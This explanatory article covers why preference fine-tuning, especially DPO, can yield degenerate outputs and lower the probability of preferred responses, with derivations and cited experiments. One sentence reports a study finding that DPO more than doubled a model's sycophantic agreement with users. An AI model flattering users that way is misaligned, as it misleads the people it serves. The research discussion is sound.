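# Degenerate outputs after preference fine-tuning: causes, evidence and tests

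## How preference fine-tuning works and what counts as a degenerate output

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents and to answer requests by imitating example answers. During preference fine-tuning, it learns from many thousands of pairs of responses, where one response in each pair has been judged better than the other for the same prompt. The model learns to favor the kind of response judged better.

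Preference fine-tuning usually helps, but it can also leave a model with unintended faults. The model may repeat a phrase until it hits a length limit, drift into another language, or finish its answer and then start writing the user's next question. These are degenerate outputs, and most explanations of them start from the formula that the training minimizes.

### Probability, token by token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

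$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a chat model, the last token of a response is a special end-of-turn token. The model has to predict this token like any other, and if it gives the token too little probability, the response runs on.

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. This log-probability is a sum over tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a log-probability of about −45, or a probability of roughly 4 in $10^{20}$. Even a natural answer is therefore very improbable as an exact string. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one response, the total probability of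 the others must rise.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage, raises the log-probability of each token in a given response. For the Hebrew and English models in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) computed the SFT loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the models were trained to write answers and not the user's questions. SFT cannot mark a response as bad, and more imitation can stop improving a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by another model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The same texts became useful again when the developers paired them with even weaker ones.

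### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The judge may be a person or another model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from Switzerland, had 24 models answer each prompt, asked one of the 24 to score the answers, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. (The judge supplied about a fifth of the preferred responses itself, and the team could not rule out that it favored its own work.)

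Pairs like these are off-policy data, meaning that the responses come from other models, people or a fixed dataset. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. The distinction is not always sharp, because responses sampled just before training begins are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the model changes.

The older way to use the pairs has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability of a judgement:

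$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

In the second step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. The standard algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity to maximize is the expected reward minus a penalty:

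$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the new model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses generated by the new model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

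### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same penalized objective but removes the separate reward model and the sampling. The derivation takes four steps.

First, find the model that would maximize the objective. It is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two models are identical.

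This optimum is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. So the second step solves the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Third, put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Fourth, write the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

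$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is the preferred response's gain in log-probability since training began, minus the rejected response's gain. DPO uses each gain, multiplied by $\beta$, as an implicit reward, so it does not need a reward model.

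Each training step pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ up and $\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The weight is largest for pairs the model still ranks wrongly and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. This shrinking seems to matter, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. They also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that simply raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. They print a summary from it that soon turns into the word "when" repeated over and over.

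In the loss, $\beta$ determines how wide a margin has to be before a pair stops contributing much. The loss on a pair drops to about 0.02 when $\beta m=4$, which takes a margin of 40 at $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, and only 8 at $\beta=0.5$, which the paper used for summarization. Some recent reports give far larger values of $\beta$ because they use a length-normalized variant, which divides each response's gain by its number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model trained with $\beta=5$, explains that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length instead of quality. The larger values are less extreme than they look, because for two responses of 250 tokens each, $\beta=25$ on the average is the same as $\beta=0.1$ on the sum.

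### What the training curves measure

When DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as margins increase. Developers usually also plot "reward accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive margin. They compute both numbers by scoring existing texts, without having the model generate any.

The DPO loss is also a relative-likelihood objective, so it depends on the margin between the two responses and not on how probable either one is. For example, the margin is 20 if the preferred response's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 10, but also if they fall by 10 and 30 respectively. At $\beta=0.1$ the loss is 0.13 in both cases. Experiments have often found that the preferred response loses probability.

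A normal-looking training curve is therefore weak evidence that the model is good. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a DPO run that converged but left the model below its SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The problem appears to have been in the routing, not the preference data. A mechanism for spreading work among the experts was still running, and 54% of tokens ended up with a different first-choice expert than before DPO. With the mechanism off, 5% did, and DPO improved the answers.

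Final benchmark scores can miss problems that appear earlier in training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of length-normalized DPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, output-format errors spiked partway through training and could be invisible at the final checkpoint. The experiment was narrow, updating 0.034% of the parameters on artificial, easily separated preference pairs, but checking intermediate checkpoints takes little extra work.

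### Five kinds of degenerate output

An output is degenerate when its form has broken down, which a reader can see without knowing whether the content is true. The invented examples below all respond to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Failure | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "The capital is Canberra. The capital is Canberra. The capital is Canberra." and so on to the length limit |
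| Language switching | "The capital is Canberra, eine Stadt im Südosten des Landes." |
| Excess length | "Canberra", then five paragraphs on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne and a list of other capitals |
| Faulty ending | "The capital of Australia is Can", where the response stops |
| Self-dialogue | The correct answer, then a thank-you and a question about New Zealand as if the user had typed them, then an answer to that |

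This definition excludes plenty of bad behavior, such as confident factual errors and flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. That is a drawback of preference fine-tuning, but it doesn't count as degenerate output because the sentences are well formed.

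Excess length is the least clear case of a degenerate output, because no particular length makes an answer broken. Added length is a failure only when the extra text doesn't help the reader. Reinforcement learning had cut the average response of the larger Apertus 1.5 model from 367 tokens to 253. The preference stage then raised it to 495, which Xu and colleagues count as a repair.

Degenerate outputs from a preference-tuned model can come from earlier training. In one SFT experiment for Apertus 1.5, about a quarter of the model's reasoning traces fell into repetition and never finished, before any preference data was used. In the released models, the preference stage reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 1.7% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the larger. Showing that the preference stage caused a fault requires comparing the model with the checkpoint from just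 before that stage.

### Falling probability is not a visible failure

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. It is measured during training and users never see it, so it belongs in a different category from the five failures.

A fall in the log-probability of a preferred response may do no harm. Suppose it falls from −45 to −55. The response is now about 22,000 times less likely, but the model would practically never have produced that exact string anyway. The user is no worse off if the lost probability went to paraphrases of the same answer, but may be much worse off if it went to broken text or to the kind of answers the judges rejected. The fall in log-probability is the same in both cases, so showing harm requires samples of what the model now writes.

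In discussions of where fine-tuning moves probability, "off-distribution" often means either that an output is unlike anything in the preference data or that it is unlikely under the reference model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in the first sense, and its examples show why the difference matters.

In a toy problem, there are three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data hold a single pair, which prefers the first response to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a model that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 is a perfect solution. PPO with a KL penalty could never arrive there, because the penalty for writing something the reference model rules out is infinite. The third response is off-distribution in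 both senses. (The example establishes what the loss permits, which is weaker than showing that training ends up there.)

They then trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response, which was missing from the preference data, from 0.11 to 0.23. A probability of 0.11 is ordinary for the reference model when there are eight responses to choose from. So although the response was off-distribution relative to the data, a check against the reference model alone would not have flagged it.

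### Where developers use these methods now

DPO remains common in the model reports of 2025 and 2026, generally as one stage among several. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 reversed the last two stages. Its smaller model trained with online DPO, which samples new responses for each batch, has a judge pick the best and worst, and updates on that pair. On the larger model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so Xu and colleagues added a round of DPO on fixed pairs before it.

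Other developers use DPO for small fixes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a light run on about 50,000 examples to correct one fault, in which the model called software tools it had not been given. In one setting, the rate of this fault fell from 1.25% to zero. Shmidman and colleagues gave their reasoning models just 30 steps of DPO after reinforcement learning, partly to stop them from switching to the language of a retrieved document.

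Reward models are also still in use. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against a reward model that is itself a language model, with extra weight in the training data on language mixing. All of these developers publish their training recipes, but Liu and colleagues point out that the makers of the leading proprietary models do not, so it is unknown how much those models depend on DPO.

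## Why the preferred response can become less likely

Researchers have reported since early 2024 that DPO can make the preferred response less likely, even though each step is meant to raise that response's probability and lower the rejected one's. The problem persists. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses to zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this fall in probability a critical issue for methods of this type.

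### One equation for two probabilities

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the reference model and two possible results of DPO training give these probabilities:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Model A multiplies the preferred response's probability by 2.25 and the rejected one's by 0.45. Model B multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio between the two factors is 5 in both models, so the margin is $\log 5\approx1.61$ in both, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is

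$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times1.61)=0.616$$

Models A and B have the same loss, although A gives the preferred response nine times in ten and B gives it half as often as the reference model did. Any model that makes the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one has this loss, so the preferred response's probability can be anything from just above zero to 10/11.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as underspecified, because training has to determine two probabilities and the loss supplies one equation. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and a model with 0.4 and 0.02 satisfies the equation, so both responses can also become more likely. (Their second solution, in which both fall, contains a slip. The partner of 0.001 should be 0.00005, not 0.0002.)

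Asadi and colleagues use soft labels, which treat each judgement as slightly uncertain, so their loss is lowest at a finite margin. The standard DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show that this loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the preferred responses stay above zero, however small they are. This result assumes that every response has its own parameter and that no response is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but not which solutions are optimal.

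In the example above, a model with probabilities of 0.2, $10^{-18}$ and 0.8 has a loss of only 0.02. Raising the preferred response from 0.4 all the way to 1 would add just 0.92 to the margin, so nearly all of a wide margin has to come from pushing the rejected response down. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise argues that the shape of the logarithm lets the rejected response dominate training. (Real responses have more room to rise, since their log-probabilities start far below zero.)

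DPO's solution is not unique, even though DPO comes from an objective with exactly one optimum. That optimum specifies a probability for every possible response, whereas a typical dataset compares two per prompt. If uncertain judgements linked all the responses to one another, the margins would fix the ratios between their probabilities, and because probabilities must add up to one, those ratios would determine each probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the missing constraint to an oversimplified regularizer, the part of the loss that should restrain the model, and shows that the complete form also constrains responses outside the data.

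### Training that starts at the reference

In the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, a model counts as optimal even though it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Training won't necessarily find this solution just because it exists.

Ordinary training from this reference would never produce that model. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results. A probability of zero corresponds to a score of minus infinity, which no finite update can change. Training would instead move toward giving the preferred response a probability of 1.

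*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) criticizes the example for different reasons. The example requires judges who are never uncertain, and it allows arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward. The paper's replacement example needs only small errors. The implicit reward is slightly too low for both responses that the reference can produce, and the probability they lose goes to the third response. With an error of 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, the third response gets almost 10%. This example is harder to dismiss as contrived, but it also shows only which solutions exist.

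If a model stores a separate score for each response, each step of plain gradient descent on the single pair in the table raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. When the margin reaches $\log 5$, the probabilities are about 0.65 for the preferred response, 0.06 for the rejected one and 0.29 for the rest. The preferred response always becomes more likely in this setting. Model B has the same loss, but this training doesn't reach it.

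So the loss alone can't explain the fall. In real language models, unlike this one, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

Fisch and colleagues study a simple bag-of-words model, which has one score per word and ignores word order. In a small example, the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", and all three words start out equally likely. The preferred response is "good film" and the rejected one is "bad film". Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad", and leaves the score of "film" unchanged because both responses contain it.

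| Margin | Probability of "good film" | Probability of "good good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.90 |

The preferred response becomes more likely at first and then less likely, because "good" becomes so likely that it takes probability from "film" in the second position. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, in such models, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training, and probability moves to strings of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Real language models take word order into account, so the effect should be less crude in them.

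*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a toy experiment that is closer to practice. A small recurrent network chose among three actions at each step of a tree. The experimenters first trained it by SFT on the preferred path and then applied DPO with a single preference pair. Both paths in the pair lost probability, and some paths absent from the data gained a substantial share. Two other losses that compare responses, IPO and SLiC, had the same effect. Training started at the reference in this experiment, which shows that it can reach the bad solutions from there.

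### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition for when a training step lowers the preferred response's probability. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities:

$$g^+=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),\qquad g^-=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

Each gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that response's log-probability fastest. A DPO step on one pair, with step size $\eta$, changes the parameters by

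$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. Therefore

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The preferred response loses probability when the inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows either way. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Leaving aside ties, there are three possible outcomes:

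| Inner product of the gradients | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than $\|g^+\|^2$ | Falls | Falls |
| Larger than $\|g^-\|^2$ | Rises | Rises |

The "good film" example moves from the first row to the second. At the start, the inner product is −0.33 and $\|g^+\|^2$ is 0.67, so the preferred response becomes more likely. At a margin of 6, the inner product is 2.53 and $\|g^+\|^2$ is 1.63, so it becomes less likely.

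Equivalently, the preferred response becomes less likely if the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, is greater than $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. With a similarity of 0.85, that happens once the rejected response's gradient is about 18% longer than the preferred one's. If the preferred response's gradient is 18% longer instead, both responses become more likely.

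Yuan and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained two openly available chat models for one pass through the data at $\beta=0.1$ and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs. Both the preferred and the rejected summaries became less likely in Llama-3 8B but more likely in Mistral 7B, especially toward the end of training. The margin between preferred and rejected summaries widened in both models. The gradients for the two summaries were very similar, at roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so modest differences in gradient length could account for either result.

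The Mistral result shows that DPO does not always make the preferred response less likely, but the paper is inconsistent about this. According to a later passage on another plot for the same model, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both tend to fall under DPO. A rise in both would also be a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe, because training would have made them more likely.

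To find out what makes the gradients similar, the team trained GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, to label the sentiment of short statements. In one version, the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In others, the label was followed by a short or long ending that was the same in both responses, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred response gained probability only in the single-word version. It lost probability in the others, and lost more with the long ending. The gradients for the two contrasting words were partly opposed, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

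That experiment is good evidence that shared text contributes to the fall, but its results don't fully match the formula. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred response lost probability in the versions with endings even though the inner product never crossed the threshold there. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The derivation also covers only one pair, whereas a training run combines the effects of thousands. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on one pair raised the preferred response, lowered the rejected one and barely affected an unrelated response. It suggests that spillover between similar responses may contribute to the fall.

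### The argument from KL divergence

A different argument says that the fall is what one should expect. It comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a team that includes the lead author of the original DPO paper. It starts from an identity that follows directly from the definition of KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

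The left side is the average change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference model. The right side is zero when training begins and negative once the two models differ. Any change in the trained model's output probabilities therefore lowers the average log-probability it gives to the reference model's responses.

This is an average over all responses, so the preferred response can still become more likely. In the table at the start of this section, if the other responses keep their proportions to one another, the average gain is −1.31 for model A and −0.47 for model B. The average falls further in model A, even though the probability of the preferred response more than doubled there.

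Rafailov and colleagues recognize this and add an assumption. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses alone before DPO. If the resulting reference model's responses have the same distribution as the preferred ones in the data, the average over preferred responses equals the average over reference responses, so it has to fall.

SFT does not make the two averages match exactly, because the model learns from a finite sample and generalizes imperfectly. DPO then trains on the preferred responses in the data, which could push their average above that of the reference model's own samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* restates the argument more accurately, with an approximation sign at this step, but gives no bound on the error.

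*The Importance of Online Data* disputes the assumption itself. It is more natural, the paper argues, to suppose that the reference model wrote both responses in each pair and a judge then chose between them. In that case the preferred and rejected responses together follow the reference distribution, and the identity applies to their combined average. If $M$ is the average margin on fresh pairs of this kind, a line of algebra gives

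$$\text{average gain of preferred responses}=\frac{M}{2}-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

With an average margin of 20, the log-probability of preferred responses rises by an average of 5 if the KL divergence is 5 and falls by 5 if it is 15. So under this assumption, the identity no longer determines whether preferred responses become more or less likely. It is even less informative when the responses come from other models, as in many current datasets.

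The team also compared DPO with and without SFT, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR. With SFT first, the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability while the margin grew. Without it, the average showed little trend and the preferred responses stayed above their starting probability. The result fits the theory, but it has another plausible explanation. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on these summaries gives them low probabilities, so DPO can make the preferred ones more likely simply because the model learns their style. SFT would already have produced much of that increase.

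Other experiments show that preferred responses can become less likely even without SFT on them first. Yuan and colleagues did no SFT of their own before DPO, and the preferred summaries still became less likely under Llama-3. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) also reports that preferred responses lost probability in base models that had not gone through SFT.

Preferred responses can also become less likely under methods other than DPO, since the identity holds for any method that changes the model. *The Importance of Online Data* illustrates this with a simulation of 100 possible responses whose scores depended on 16 shared features. The preference data covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely and, as a by-product, lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

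### Permission, expectation and cause

These arguments support claims of different strength. One solution in which the preferred response has lost probability, such as model B, is enough to show that the loss permits a fall. Showing that we should expect a fall requires some knowledge of the reference model and the source of the preferred responses. Showing what causes a fall requires identifying what lowers the probability during training, ideally by changing that factor and checking whether the fall changes too.

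Papers on the subject sometimes mistake one of these for another. Asadi and colleagues call underspecification the "root cause" of the collapse in probability. Underspecification makes the collapse possible, but the model with separate scores has the same underspecified loss, and its preferred response becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes the KL argument as a proof that DPO "inevitably" lowers the preferred response's probability. The paper that made the KL argument also reports a counterexample, a Pythia run without SFT in which preferred responses stayed above their starting probability.

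Gradient entanglement is the closest to a causal explanation, because it describes the update itself and because changing the shared text in the sentiment experiment changed the fall in the preferred response's probability. But shared text can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred response can also lose probability when both responses are single tokens, which share no text. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token gains probability in this case, assuming that only the model's last layer learns and that the plausible tokens start out equally likely. However, *Unintentional Unalignment* trained models on one prompt with single-token responses, and the preferred token still lost probability.

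## Similar response pairs and where the lost probability goes

The experiment in which single preferred tokens lost probability comes from *Unintentional Unalignment*, a larger study of where that probability goes. In it, Noam Razin, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues at Princeton introduced the term likelihood displacement and sorted cases by their outcome. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they reword it, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Mathematics problems, unlike requests for poems, have few good answers, so almost any displacement on them is catastrophic.

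### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to answer with a single token. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with a preferred and a rejected token such as "No" and "Never". They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens, choosing the prompt at random each time. They excluded any run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

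| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
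| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" with a space in front, which is a separate token. This shift is benign. When the two tokens meant nearly the same thing, some of the lost probability went to tokens with a different or even opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

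Each of these numbers is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. In the OLMo runs that preferred "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. The reversal of meaning was brief, since by step 25 "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens that had gained most, and "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was on average more likely after 100 steps than before training. The experiment is good evidence that displacement doesn't require long responses or large datasets, but weaker evidence that the damage lasts.

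Reversals were also rarer in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning. The preferred token's probability still fell by 0.10 to 0.99 in these models, but probability moved from "No" to "Yes" only in Gemma-2B.

### The difference between two token vectors

Razin and colleagues start their explanation from the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the prompt $x$ into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, and the token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

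DPO widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected token. That gap is $\langle W_{y^+}-W_{y^-},\,h\rangle$, so the hidden vector moves in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. The move changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. For any token $z$ outside the pair, the rate of change during training is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=C\,\big(\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle+c\big)$$

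where $C$ is positive and $c$ is the same for all such tokens. Tokens whose vectors point along the difference gain most. They need not resemble the preferred token, because whatever the preferred and rejected tokens have in common cancels out of the difference.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can favor an opposite. Let the first coordinate stand for denial and the second for mildness, with "No" at $(2,0)$, "Never" at $(2,-2)$ and "Yes" at $(-2,1)$. "No" and "Never" are equally strong denials, so the difference between them is $(0,2)$, which is pure mildness. The inner product of this difference with "Yes" is 2, with "No" it is 0, and with "Never" it is −4. Suppose the hidden vector starts at $(1,1)$ and training moves it along the difference:

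| Hidden vector | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| (1, 4) | 0.50 | under 0.001 | 0.50 |
| (1, 5) | 0.27 | under 0.001 | 0.73 |

"No" gains a little probability while "Never" still has some to lose. After that, "Yes" overtakes "No". The margin in the last row is 8, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss there is still 0.37, so DPO would keep changing the model in the same direction long after "Never" has lost almost all its probability.

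The example holds the token vectors fixed. In real training they also change, which gives "No" an extra push upward proportional to the squared length of $h$, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. According to the full theorem, the preferred token does worse the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

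In the reverse case, where the hidden vector is fixed and training changes only the token vectors, Razin and colleagues prove that training on one such pair never lowers the preferred token's probability. The squeezing effect is the shift of probability to a model's most likely output when training penalizes an unlikely one. Because the linear model behind that idea has fixed hidden vectors, Razin and colleagues conclude that the effect cannot fully explain displacement.

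They also measured the token vectors in their three models. In all six settings, the part of $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ perpendicular to the preferred token's vector was longer than the part along it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16, close to the invented example. A long perpendicular part explains how probability can go to unrelated tokens, but it does not predict when this will happen. In OLMo-1B, for example, the lengths were 2.01 and 1.53 for "Yes" over "No", where the shift was benign, and 2.26 and 1.62 for "No" over "Never", where some of the shift was not benign.

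### A score for whole responses

A response of many tokens has a hidden vector at each position, computed from the prompt and the tokens so far. Write $H^+$ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, of the pair is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. For example, if $H^+=(3,1)$, a rejected response with $H^-=(4,1)$ gives a score of 3, and one with $H^-=(1,3)$ gives −4. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model and no training.

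The score simplifies the exact theorem for whole responses, in which every inner product between two positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on what the model predicts at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive, and they set all of them to 1. This approximation is rough, so the score needs an empirical test.

"Similarity" is a slightly misleading name for what the CHES score measures, because two identical responses score exactly zero. To score above zero, the rejected response's sum must extend further than the preferred one's in the same direction, which can easily happen when the rejected response is longer. In current models nearly all the inner products are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on one dataset), so extra tokens in the rejected response usually raise the score. In one of the lowest-scoring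 pairs for that model, the preferred response was a 508-token crab bisque recipe and the rejected response was 16 tokens long and contained no recipe.

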